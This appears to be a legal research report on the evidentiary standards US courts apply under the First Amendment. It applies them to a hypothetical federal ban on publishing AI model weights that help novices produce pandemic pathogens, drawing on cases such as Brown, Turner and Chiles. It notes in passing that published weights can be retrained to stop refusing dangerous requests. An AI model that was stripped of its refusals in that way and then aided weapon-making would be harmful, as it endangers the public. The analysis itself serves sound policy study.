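# How much evidence of catastrophic misuse US courts require before publication can be restricted

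## The legal question and a sample ban

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech," but courts have never treated this as an absolute bar. The government may restrict speech if it can justify the restriction, and judges have developed several tests for how strong the justification must be. These tests are harder to apply to a forecast, such as a prediction that someone will use a published AI model to make a biological weapon, than to harm that has already happened. US courts have not settled how much evidence they would require for such a forecast before letting the government stop publication.

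Lawmakers may soon force courts to answer this question. In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. On December 4, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed a model bill that goes further. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety tests and ban the most dangerous systems. The group notes that no federal law yet requires developers to evaluate such risks before release.

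### Who has to prove what

The First Amendment binds only the government. Its text names Congress, but courts also apply it to federal agencies, states and cities. A company that declines to publish its own model, or a website that takes down a file, raises no constitutional question.

For most laws, the burden of proof is on the challenger. If someone challenges a city's cap on the height of garden fences, the court asks only whether some legitimate reason could explain the cap. Lawyers call this rational-basis review. The city does not need studies or testimony, and the reason does not have to be the one the council had in mind. The challenger has to rule out every plausible reason, and nearly always loses.

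When a law limits speech, the burden usually shifts to the government, which must justify the law with more than a rational reason. It must support that justification with a record of findings, testimony, studies and other material before the legislature and the court. Judges call this heightened scrutiny, and it has two levels, intermediate and strict.

Intermediate scrutiny applies when a law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content. For example, a ban on loudspeakers in residential streets after ten at night applies equally to a campaign rally and an ice-cream van. To defend the ban, the city has to show that it serves an important interest, such as letting people sleep, and that it does not burden substantially more speech than necessary to serve that interest. The city does not have to choose the least restrictive rule available.

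If the city banned only loudspeakers carrying political messages, a court would apply strict scrutiny, the test for most laws that target speech for its content. Few laws pass this test, which requires the ban to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The court would strike down the ban if a milder measure would work as well.

Both formulas address how important the government's aim is and how closely the law fits that aim, which lawyers call tailoring. They give much less guidance on how sure the government must be of its facts, and the Supreme Court has taken three approaches to that question. It required proof of a direct causal link between speech and harm in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), accepted reasonable predictions drawn from substantial evidence in the two *Turner Broadcasting* decisions of the 1990s, and deferred heavily to officials'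 own prediction in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010).

### Serious, likely, preventable

Arguments about catastrophic risk tend to mix together how severe the harm would be, how likely it is on the evidence, and whether the restriction would reduce it. A deliberate pandemic would be so severe that few judges would hesitate to call preventing one a compelling interest. But that severity is not evidence that a particular AI model makes a pandemic more likely. Even if there is good evidence that a model would help an attacker, a ban on publishing it might not stop the attacker, who may already have another model that works as well.

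A current dispute over printable guns is similar. New Jersey makes it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm. Gun deaths are plainly serious, but a state might have a lot of evidence or very little about how many of them printable files would cause. How much the ban achieves is a separate question. Defense Distributed, the Texas company challenging the law, released its files in 2012–2013 and briefly in 2018, and its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) puts the downloads that followed in the millions. With that many copies already in circulation, a ban on new distribution may prevent few guns from being printed, though it may still slow down someone who does not know where to look.

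Courts mostly consider the seriousness of the harm when assessing the government's interest, its likelihood when assessing the record, and the effect of the restriction when assessing tailoring. The government's interest is the easiest of these to establish, so a government lawyer who argues only about death tolls leaves the harder questions of likelihood and tailoring unanswered.

### Open weights and biological uplift

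An AI model of the kind at issue consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training. A typical model's weights are billions of numbers in a file of many gigabytes, as Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. Many leading American developers keep the file private, run the model on their own servers and sell access to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, defines open-weight models as ones that anyone can download and modify. Supporters see this as the main attraction. According to an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August, open weights widen access to advanced AI and give users more control over the technology they rely on. A ban would therefore remove some benefits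 even if every model it covered were dangerous.

A developer that hosts its own model can refuse a request, suspend a user or withdraw the model. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them, share them and retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A court could order the developer to take the weights off its website, but copies already downloaded would still work.

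The legal problem is so much about prediction because, by the time the government has proof that a model's published weights cause harm, it can no longer recall them. With most other speech, it can wait to see what harm follows and then legislate. This is a good reason to let a legislature act early, though it does not make the harm more likely.

The harm at issue would come from biological uplift, which is the increase in a person's ability to make a biological weapon from using an AI model, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet. If, hypothetically, 5 in 100 novices could complete a laboratory task with only a search engine and 8 in 100 could do it with a model's help, the uplift on that task would be three percentage points. Uplift depends as much on the alternative as on the model. A model may give accurate, detailed answers about virology and still provide little uplift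 because the same material is easy to find online. Uplift also depends on the person, since a trained virologist may gain almost nothing from advice that would greatly help a beginner.

### The sample statute

In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued export controls on model weights, which it moved to rescind that May. The controls let developers publish weights without a license. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, quotes the department's reason, that the benefits "currently outweigh the risks." Suppose Congress now reaches the opposite conclusion about one class of models and passes the following hypothetical law, which is simpler than a real one would be.

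> **Section 1. Findings.** Congress finds that a deliberate pandemic could kill millions of people; that some AI models would substantially help a novice produce a pathogen that could cause one; that no one can recall a model's weights after publication; and that a ban on publishing the weights of such models will make a deliberate pandemic less likely. **Section 2. Ban.** No person may knowingly publish the weights of a model that the federal evaluator has found would make a novice substantially more able to produce a pandemic pathogen than a novice who has only the internet. **Section 3. Penalty.** An individual who violates section 2 faces up to five years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to $50 million. **Section 4. Exceptions.** The ban does not apply to (a) access to a model that stays on its developer's servers; (b) transfers of weights to researchers whom the evaluator has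 approved; (c) papers, source code and test results about a model; or (d) weights that were already public when the evaluator made its finding.

Under this law, Congress predicts that models of this kind are dangerous and that a ban will help, while the evaluator makes a prediction only about each model it tests. A developer could argue that the whole statute is invalid or that the evaluator was wrong about the developer's model, and the relevant evidence would differ. Studies of how novices perform with a range of models are relevant to Congress's prediction. The evaluator's finding depends on its tests of a single model and on how it interprets "substantially".

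The sample ban covers "any model" with the forbidden capability, so it applies to specialized biological AI tools as well as chatbots and doesn't distinguish between them. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats, treats general-purpose AI and specialized biological AI tools as separate governance problems.

Under section 2, the evaluator also compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has only the internet, leaving out other AI models that anyone can already download. A model could therefore fall under the ban even if its marginal risk, the risk its release adds to what is already possible, was close to zero. This is a practical concern because exception (d) leaves in circulation whatever developers published before the evaluator assessed it.

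A developer would probably also argue that an official finding that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be invalid. This objection is separate from the tests described above, and if it succeeded, it would make the government's task even harder.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

This scrutiny applies only if the First Amendment does, and the New Jersey gun-file case has unsettled the law on that point. On February 12, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed. The judges agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but refused to presume that it does, because code makes machines do things. Anyone invoking the amendment must show that the particular use of code burdened by the law communicates ideas. The amendment does not cover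 "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent."

So the speaker must show that the code counts as speech before the government has to justify restricting it. To decide this, the Third Circuit told judges to consider the technical nature of the code (source code, which people can read, or object code, which machines run), how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed failed because its complaint listed file types and asserted their scientific, artistic and political value without explaining what the files conveyed or how anyone used them. The company had declined the trial court's offer to let it add those facts. The appeals court therefore never weighed New Jersey's reasons for the law and gave no guidance on how much evidence a state needs once code counts as speech.

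In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared encryption source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. On that view, the First Amendment covers source code, and what the code can do matters only when the court examines the government's justification. The Third Circuit later rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use, and writing one does not make a machine carry out a task.

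Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to settle the conflict, in petition No. 26-184. New Jersey waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on September 24. A single justice can prompt such a request, as Edwards (2026) notes in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, and it does not mean that the Court will hear the case. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) lists New Jersey's brief in opposition on November 25 and, as of early December, no decision on the petition. If the justices take the case, they might still avoid the question about code, because the petition also covers whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey. If they decline, the Third Circuit's rule stays in force within that circuit, but the denial would not mean that the Supreme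 Court endorses it.

The rest of this report assumes that publishing weights is speech. The assumption favors developers, and it may be wrong. In the Third Circuit, a developer would have to explain what a list of several billion numbers communicates, and to whom. Rozenshtein argues that weights serve primarily as instructions to machines, another essay in Lawfare holds that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech," and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, calls the matter unclear. Without the assumption, there would be little left to ask about evidence, because the sample statute would face only rational-basis review and Congress could win without producing any studies. Judges and scholars also disagree about which level of scrutiny would apply. *Junger* chose intermediate scrutiny for source code, while the "pure speech" essay argues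 for strict scrutiny of language models, so the statute has to be tested at every level.

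## Strict scrutiny: proof that speech causes the harm

The strictest of the three approaches comes from a case about video games. In 2005 California prohibited the sale or rental of "violent video games" to minors and required an "18" label on them. The law covered games in which a player can kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, but only if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors," offended community standards of what is suitable for them, and lacked serious value for them. Violators faced a civil fine of up to $1,000. Adults could still buy the games for themselves or their children. The video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law, and won in both lower courts.

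In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), seven of the nine justices agreed that California's law was invalid, but only five agreed on what was wrong with the state's evidence. Justice Scalia wrote the majority opinion, joined by Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts, would have struck the law down only because its definition was too vague. Justices Thomas and Breyer dissented. Thomas argued from history that the freedom of speech never included a right to address children without going through their parents, so his dissent did not depend on the evidence of harm.

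### What California had to prove

California first tried to avoid a heavy burden of proof by modeling its law on a New York ban on selling sexual material to minors. The Court had upheld that ban in 1968 after asking only whether the legislature's belief in the harm was irrational. The majority refused to apply the same test to violent stories because, unlike obscenity, they have not historically fallen outside the First Amendment. A legislature also cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that the speech's social harms outweigh its value. California therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny.

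Under that test, Scalia wrote, a state must identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech is actually necessary to solve it. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. It argued that it did not need to, because the first *Turner* decision had let Congress make a predictive judgment and California's legislature had made one based on competing psychological studies. The majority replied that the Court in *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, and that California's burden was "much higher." It added that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty.

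When the evidence is inconclusive, the rule about uncertainty decides which side loses. Suppose five competent studies find that some kind of speech causes harm and five find no harm. A legislature that needs only a reasonable basis for its prediction can choose to believe the first five. Under *Brown*, the law fails on the same evidence, even though the harm may be real.

### What the studies measured

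California relied mainly on the work of Craig Anderson and a few other research psychologists. Every court to consider their studies had rejected them, and the majority did the same. It agreed with the appeals court that nearly all of the research showed correlation rather than causation and that most of the studies had admitted flaws in their methods. Violent games and aggression could be correlated because aggressive children seek out such games, or because children with little supervision both play more of them and get into more fights.

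Some studies compared children who had just played a violent game with children who had just played a nonviolent one. In one study, the first group was more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." Others found that children felt more aggressive or made louder noises for a few minutes after a violent game. A well-run comparison of this kind can show causation, but these studies measured outcomes far removed from violence. The majority called the effects "minuscule" and said that preventing children from writing "explode" is not a compelling interest. Even a sound experiment may not be enough under strict scrutiny if the outcome it measures is a poor stand-in for the harm the law is meant to prevent.

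The effects were also no larger than those of media that California did not restrict. Anderson had testified in a similar lawsuit that the effect sizes for violent games were "about the same" as for television violence. Researchers had found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, or looked at a picture of a gun.

California did not restrict any of those, which made its law "wildly underinclusive," and the majority considered this enough by itself to defeat the law. Restricting too little speech counts against a law because it suggests that the government dislikes a particular speaker or viewpoint and is using the stated harm as a pretext. California also let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child a game it considered dangerous, without requiring proof of the relationship. The majority did not believe that a state would treat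 a serious problem that way.

The industry's own age ratings further weakened the state's case, because California had to justify its law by what it would add to existing safeguards. The Federal Trade Commission found that by 2009 only about 20 percent of under-17s could still buy games rated for mature players. Breyer thought the state still had a compelling interest in closing that gap, but the majority answered that the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point by which its goals are advanced."

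### Breyer, Alito and the majority's replies

Breyer also applied strict scrutiny, but he treated it as a test of proportionality, weighing the injury to speech against the importance of the state's interest, the law's likely effect and the available alternatives. He considered the injury modest because the law stopped only minors who tried to buy an extremely violent game without a parent's help.

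He also found much more in the research than the majority did. He cited longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, reporting that heavier exposure to violent games caused a rise in aggression. He also cited randomized laboratory experiments and reviews that pooled many studies. Some of the research found that playing a violent game made people more aggressive than watching one did, which, if correct, meant that games differed from cartoons.

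With help from the Court's library, Breyer listed the peer-reviewed articles on the subject in two appendixes. One has 115 articles supporting the view that violent games cause psychological harm, and the other has 34 that reject it or do not support it. These totals are less informative than they look because a few researchers wrote a large share of both lists. Anderson wrote or co-wrote about 20 of the 115, and a critic named Ferguson wrote or co-wrote 12 of the 34. In one article, Ferguson argues that journals favor positive findings on this subject, which would inflate the longer list.

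Breyer wrote that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say which researchers were right. But professional bodies with that expertise, including the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association, had reviewed the research and warned of a significant risk. He considered that sufficient reason to defer to an elected legislature. He noted that the Court had deferred in *Turner* under intermediate scrutiny and, only a year before *Brown*, in *Holder*, which he read as a strict scrutiny case.

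Alito worried that judges were too sure of themselves about an unfamiliar technology. He wrote that its social effects might become apparent only with time, and that legislators might be better placed to assess them. He doubted that acting out a realistic killing in a game was much like reading about one. He also predicted that many people would read the decision as barring any regulation of minors' access to violent games without the kind of evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable given the nature of the phenomenon in question."

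The majority answered both justices in a footnote. It said the studies did concern the new technology and failed to show harm "with the degree of certitude that strict scrutiny requires." Alito had said he was not sure whether games differed from other media in a way that mattered legally, and the majority replied that this doubt meant the state had not met its burden. It also said that most of Breyer's research was outside the record, and that he admitted he could not say whether the studies on his side were right.

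These replies hold up on the burden of proof, because a judge who cannot tell who is right must rule against the party that has to prove its case. They are weaker on the science. The majority did not discuss the longitudinal studies Breyer cited or the experiments that compared playing with watching. It also did not mention *Holder* or answer Alito's point about unobtainable evidence. When the evidence cannot yet exist, the rule on uncertainty means the speaker always wins. That may be tolerable for video games, since researchers can keep studying them and a legislature can try again. The justices did not have to consider speech that might cause an irreversible disaster before the evidence exists.

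### *Playboy* and *Alvarez*

Scalia took the "actual problem" requirement and the rule on uncertainty from *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000). Congress had told cable operators to scramble sexually explicit channels completely or show them only late at night, because imperfect scrambling let bits of picture and sound reach homes that did not subscribe. The Court struck down the law because the government had little more than anecdotes about how often children saw or heard this material, and any household could already ask its operator to block a channel.

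Moshirnia (2011) notes that *Playboy* was a 5–4 decision and that Scalia dissented. Eleven years later, Scalia based his *Brown* opinion on *Playboy*, but applied it to a somewhat different gap in the evidence. In *Playboy*, the government mainly lacked evidence of how widespread the problem was, while in *Brown* it mainly lacked evidence that the speech caused harm at all.

The phrase "direct causal link" was new to free speech law in 2011, according to *An Actual Problem in First Amendment Jurisprudence*, a law review article on the doctrine's early influence. Scalia used it to describe what California admitted it could not show, and he did not define "direct." The phrase soon became a requirement. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had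 falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. Justice Kennedy's opinion required a direct causal link between the restriction and the injury it was meant to prevent. The government had no evidence that such lies lowered the public's regard for real medals, and other people could expose the liars.

*Brown* required the government to prove that the speech causes the harm, whereas Kennedy's opinion in *Alvarez* required proof that the restriction would prevent it. A government could prove one but not the other, for instance if the speech is harmful but the audience can easily get it elsewhere. The sample statute depends on proving both. But only four of the nine justices, including Kennedy, supported his version. Breyer and Kagan also voted to strike down the law but applied intermediate scrutiny, and Scalia dissented.

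### Social media and minors

Since 2024, courts have applied these rules to research on teenagers and social media, which is disputed in much the same way as the research on games. An Ohio law requires many social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 agrees to their terms, and to deny the child access without it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Snap and TikTok, sued in January 2024.

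Judge Algenon Marbley first blocked Ohio's social media law temporarily because it was poorly tailored, calling it a "breathtakingly blunt instrument," as quoted in WYSU's *Ohio's parental permission law for social media put on further pause* (2024). He blocked it permanently in April 2025, this time addressing the evidence. According to MediaPost's *Judge Permanently Blocks Ohio Social Media Law*, Ohio's research examined correlations between social media and harm to teenagers, not causation, and the state had not shown that the full range of "thousands" of covered websites caused harm. Courthouse News Service reported that he concluded Ohio had failed in the same way as California.

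The Sixth Circuit reversed him in June 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. Judge Eric Clay agreed that strict scrutiny applied but found that Ohio had satisfied it. He relied on the Surgeon General's advisory on social media and on research linking the platforms to depression and body dysmorphia. He acknowledged that much of the evidence establishes only correlation but added that some experiments pointed to a causal effect. The parties had agreed to skip discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, so no trial had tested this evidence.

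Clay gave two reasons for treating the case differently from *Brown*. The first was that California had restricted games for what they depicted, while Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of using social media, such as lost sleep, regardless of what a child saw there. The second was that he considered Ohio's evidence stronger. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, because much of Scalia's opinion reflects a fear that the government is really punishing ideas.

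The second is hard to reconcile with the burden of proof in *Brown*. Clay described the link between social media and serious harm as "potentially significant," which sounds like the ambiguous proof that Scalia said was not enough. He also faulted NetChoice for not showing that other media have the same effects, although California lost *Brown* partly because its own expert said they did. The Sixth Circuit opinion then treated the evidence as sufficient because the link seemed "neither novel nor implausible," and cited *Turner* to say that attacks on the evidence would at most create a factual dispute.

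No other judge on the panel joined Clay's view of the evidence. Judge Alice Batchelder concurred only in the judgment, and by Clay's account she would not have reached the merits because NetChoice had not laid out the full range of the law's applications. Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. The panel therefore revived the law without a majority holding that correlational research can satisfy strict scrutiny. NetChoice has won against similar laws in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia, according to the ABA Journal's *Ohio restrictions on kids' use of social media restored by court*. Still, two judges reached opposite conclusions after applying nominally the same test to the same record, so the test does not settle how much disputed research is enough.

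### *Chiles v. Salazar*

In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that forbids licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only conversation, argued that the law censored what she could say to clients. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct and applied rational-basis review. Eight justices disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint because it let counselors affirm a client's identity but not help a client who wanted to change it.

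The majority did not weigh Colorado's evidence of harm. It was reviewing the denial of a preliminary injunction, and it sent the case back for further proceedings under a more demanding test. Justice Jackson set out the evidence in her dissent. An American Psychological Association report found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood can change adult same-sex orientation, and it recorded patients' accounts of depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts. A commentary from the American Constitution Society (2026) argues that this record leaves Colorado well placed to satisfy strict scrutiny in the lower courts.

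Gorsuch made two remarks that bear on proof. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, in which doctors can be liable for what they say. He answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove that the doctor's breach caused an actual injury, and that requiring such proof can leave room for protected speech. Colorado's law punished counselors without requiring that proof. He also warned against deferring to medical consensus, noting that psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Under Colorado's reasoning, a state at that time could have punished counselors who affirmed their gay clients.

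The warning conflicts with Breyer's approach to video games, which was to rely on professional bodies when judges cannot assess the science themselves. The majority did not say what should replace expert consensus, and experts would supply most of the evidence in a case about a technical danger. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the Court was inconsistent, because in *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025) it let Tennessee restrict gender-affirming care for minors against the prevailing medical view. But *Skrmetti* was not a speech case, and the Court applied rational-basis review, which put the burden of proof on the challengers. In *Chiles* the state bore that burden, which explains at least part of the difference.

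*Chiles* may also matter less for laws that do not favor one side of a debate. Kagan, joined by Sotomayor, wrote separately that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question. She noted that the Court has often relaxed its scrutiny when there was no realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas. The government would surely cite her opinion to defend a ban on model weights that would help people make pathogens, since such a ban takes no side in any debate.

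### Past harm or strong experiments

None of these decisions settles whether the government must show that speech has already hurt someone. The phrase "actual problem" suggests that it must, since an actual problem is normally one that already exists. *Playboy* also suggests this, because the Court wanted to know how often the signals reached children.

Other parts of *Brown* are more favorable to experiments. The majority complained that the studies did not prove that violent games cause minors to act aggressively, "which would at least be a beginning," but it did not ask California to name children whom games had made violent. Experiments are a standard way to prove causation, and they can do so before anyone is hurt, as when a crash test shows that a seat belt will fail. *Brown* therefore seems better read as allowing experiments to prove that speech causes harm, although no Supreme Court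 holding confirms this.

An experiment would still have to avoid the weaknesses of the video game research. Suppose researchers randomly gave some novices access to an AI model and others only the internet, and the group with the model completed far more of the laboratory steps needed to grow a harmless virus. That would be good evidence that the model caused the difference. The government would also have to show that the result carries over to a dangerous virus, that the effect is large, and that people could not get the same help from sources the law does not restrict.

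Someone with the necessary skills would still have to decide to use them to kill people. A judge could hold that this person's crime makes the link between publication and harm indirect. Another judge could reply that the feared harm in *Brown* also depended on players' choices, and that the majority never gave this as a reason for rejecting the evidence. No ethical experiment can test whether someone would decide to kill, so if courts insist on direct proof of this step, the government could not meet the standard until after the first attack.

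## Intermediate scrutiny: reasonable predictions from substantial evidence

In *Brown*, California relied unsuccessfully on two decisions about cable television, usually called *Turner I* and *Turner II*. In the early 1990s, about 60 percent of American households subscribed to cable and the rest relied on free broadcasts. Most places had a single cable company, which decided what its subscribers could watch. Local broadcast stations wanted the cable company to carry them because they depended on advertising, and advertisers paid for large audiences.

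In October 1992, Congress overrode a presidential veto to pass a law that made cable companies carry local stations. Under these "must-carry" rules, cable systems with more than 12 channels, except the smallest, had to reserve up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried, usually for free. Similar rules covered public stations. After three years of hearings, Congress found that cable companies had the power and the motive to drop local stations, because they competed with the stations for advertising and often had stakes in cable channels. It predicted that without the rules, the companies would drop many more stations, which would then decline or fail, and homes without cable would have less to watch.

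Cable companies and cable channels challenged the rules. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994), or *Turner I*, five Supreme Court justices held that intermediate scrutiny applied. The rules burdened speech, since choosing channels is an editorial decision and cable channels could not use the slots reserved for broadcasters. But Congress had favored broadcasters because of how they transmitted their programs, regardless of the programs' content. The other four justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

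### Why *Turner I* sent the case back

Justice Kennedy readily accepted that free local television and a variety of information sources were important aims. He then asked whether the rules would achieve them. When the government restricts speech to prevent a future harm, he wrote, it must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will relieve it "in a direct and material way." Only three other justices joined this part of his opinion, so it was a plurality opinion. In 1997, a majority also asked whether the harm was real and whether the law would materially relieve it.

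Kennedy took this test from *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), which he had also written. Florida had forbidden accountants to solicit business clients in person or by telephone, on the theory that those who did so would be more likely to mislead clients or compromise their own independence. The Court struck down the ban because Florida's accountancy board had offered no studies or even anecdotes of such misconduct, though it could have gathered evidence about how accountants behave. The board relied instead on its own suppositions and an affidavit from a former chairman that repeated them.

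Kennedy accepted that predictions about the television industry were harder to document. Legislators, he wrote, often have to forecast events for which "complete empirical support may be unavailable." Judges should therefore check that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence," without reweighing that evidence or substituting their own forecasts. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the conclusion, even if someone else might conclude otherwise.

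The government's evidence failed even this lenient test in 1994. Its main support for the claim that cable companies would drop stations was a 1988 study by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates broadcasting and cable. About 20 percent of cable systems had reported dropping or refusing a local station at least once, but the study did not show when this had happened or how many of the stations were soon reinstated. The evidence of financial damage was even weaker. The plurality noted that no one had presented evidence that any station had gone bankrupt, given up its license, cut back its broadcasts or lost serious revenue because of a cable company's decision.

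The plurality also lacked evidence about the burden on speech. It could not tell how many cable channels would lose their places, how far companies could meet the requirement with unused capacity, or whether a milder measure would work. The lower court had ruled for the government on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is proper only when no important fact is in dispute. The Supreme Court sent the case back so that both sides could produce more evidence.

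Justice Stevens thought the government had already shown enough. Most cable subscribers received all their television through the cable, so he considered it "a practical certainty" that a dropped station would suffer. Even if no cable company had ever dropped a station, he argued, Congress could infer from the companies' power and financial interests that they soon would. He also doubted that more factfinding would help, because some of the plurality's questions depended on choices by the cable companies, which might adjust their behavior to influence the case. He voted to send the case back only because otherwise no outcome would have had a majority.

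Stevens's approach would let Congress restrict speech based on reasoning about incentives alone, at least for economic rules with an incidental effect on speech. The plurality did not rule out such reasoning, and it quoted an appeals court's statement that the government needs "either empirical support or at least sound reasoning." But it still asked for evidence that dropped stations were harmed, even though it had three years of hearings, a formal congressional finding, and a plausible account of the companies' motives.

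### The figures in *Turner II*

The parties spent another 18 months gathering evidence, and the record grew to tens of thousands of pages. The lower court again ruled for the government without a trial. In *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997), or *Turner II*, the Supreme Court upheld the must-carry rules five to four. Kennedy wrote the main opinion, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices Stevens and Souter. Justice Breyer cast the fifth vote but did not accept that the rules were needed to protect fair competition. He relied on the other two aims, preserving free local television and a variety of sources.

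The fuller record contained much more evidence about dropped stations. In the 1988 study, 280 of the 912 stations that responded had been dropped or refused by at least one cable system. Even if this had happened to no other station in the country, that was 21 percent of all stations. An expert for the government's side calculated that by the time Congress acted, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year, in 7,945 incidents. In 1989, the typical system did not carry about 11 percent of local stations. By 1992, according to one of the cable industry's own experts, that share was between 19 and 31 percent.

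The government now had evidence of financial harm as well. Dozens of broadcasters had told Congress or the FCC about bankruptcies, reduced operations and lost revenue after cable companies dropped them, and stations that cable companies didn't carry struggled to borrow money. A large cable company's internal study estimated that losing 5 percent of its cable viewers would cost a popular station in a major market $1.48 million in gross revenue. Across the industry, broadcasters' advertising revenue fell 11 percent after inflation between 1986 and 1991, while cable's nearly doubled.

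The cable companies had strong figures too. In the years without must-carry rules, only 31 stations went off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and about 263 new ones started. The average cable system voluntarily carried the stations that accounted for about 97 percent of viewing in homes without cable. A reasonable legislator could have concluded from these figures that broadcasting was in no danger.

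Kennedy acknowledged this and said it did not matter. The Court was deciding only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and rested on substantial evidence, not whether it was right "as an objective matter." Growth in broadcasting had slowed from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent in 1992, and more stations were failing. The recession of the early 1990s might have explained the decline as well as competition from cable did, but "it was for Congress to determine the better explanation." Congress could project the trend forward and did not have to wait "until the entire harm occurs." Under *Brown*, the doubt about what caused the decline would have counted against the government.

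The evidence on tailoring was less disputed. Because of the rules, broadcasters had gained 5,880 of roughly 500,000 channels nationwide. Cable companies had used spare capacity to meet their obligations 87 percent of the time, and 94.5 percent of systems had not dropped any programming. The companies conceded that they would drop most of the added stations if they could, so the burden was about the same size as the benefit.

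Kennedy also checked the alternatives, such as a switch that would in theory have let viewers change between cable and an antenna. Congress had rejected this option for reasons it could document, including a 1991 study that found that only 11.7 percent of television sets connected to cable had both an antenna and a switch, and that only 38 percent of the households with a switch had ever used it.

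### O'Connor's dissent

The four dissenters thought the majority had deferred so much that it had stopped checking the government's case. O'Connor (1997), joined by Justices Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, accepted that courts owe deference to Congress's predictions. But she cited *Edenfield* and other cases for the view that judges must still independently test whether the findings are reasonable and whether the law fits its goals. Courts may not "substitute speculation for evidence," she wrote. She maintained that the rules deserved strict scrutiny, but argued that they failed intermediate scrutiny too.

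One of her complaints was that the testimony about cable companies' motive to drop stations came mainly from representatives of broadcasters and their allies, who were now parties to the case. Kennedy replied that legislatures normally hear from the people a law would affect. The cable industry had sent its own witnesses, including Ted Turner, and much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources that Congress could check. Kennedy's answer is fair as far as it goes, since a rule against interested witnesses would exclude most of the testimony any legislature hears.

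O'Connor also doubted that cable companies had a motive to drop stations to capture their advertisers. One estimate from the government's side put advertising at 1 to 5 percent of revenue for most large cable systems. Subscriptions brought in most of the rest, so a company that dropped a popular station would risk losing much more than it gained. Kennedy answered that subscribers would give up a handful of stations to get dozens of cable channels, and cited expert evidence that all but the most popular stations had little effect on subscriptions.

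O'Connor's criticism of the station counts was stronger. The Court had figures for how often cable systems dropped stations, but it had not connected them to particular markets or audiences. She wanted to know how many stations a household without cable would still receive, and whether anyone watched the ones at risk. Federal Trade Commission staff found in 1991 that most of the stations left off cable were remote stations duplicating a network's programs or local stations with few viewers. The total of 1,261 dropped stations illustrates her point. The country had only about 1,356 stations in 1988, so nearly every station must have lost a place on some system, and most plainly survived.

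She also questioned whether the rules were reversing the harm. Two-thirds of the drops in place in mid-1992, measured by subscribers affected, were still in place two years later, 19 months after the rules took effect. Many of those stations may not have qualified under the rules. Kennedy called it "an improper burden" to demand that Congress sort out such details before legislating. He seems right about what Congress must do in advance, but that does not explain why a court should ignore the results once it has them. The majority's better evidence on this point was the 5,880 added channels, which showed that the rules helped some stations, though not how many they saved.

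### What the deference covers

Kennedy gave two reasons in *Turner II* for giving Congress so much deference. Congress is better equipped than a court to collect information, especially about complex regulation and industries "undergoing rapid economic and technological change," and courts should respect its constitutional role as the lawmaker. The first reason applies to artificial intelligence at least as well as it did to cable television.

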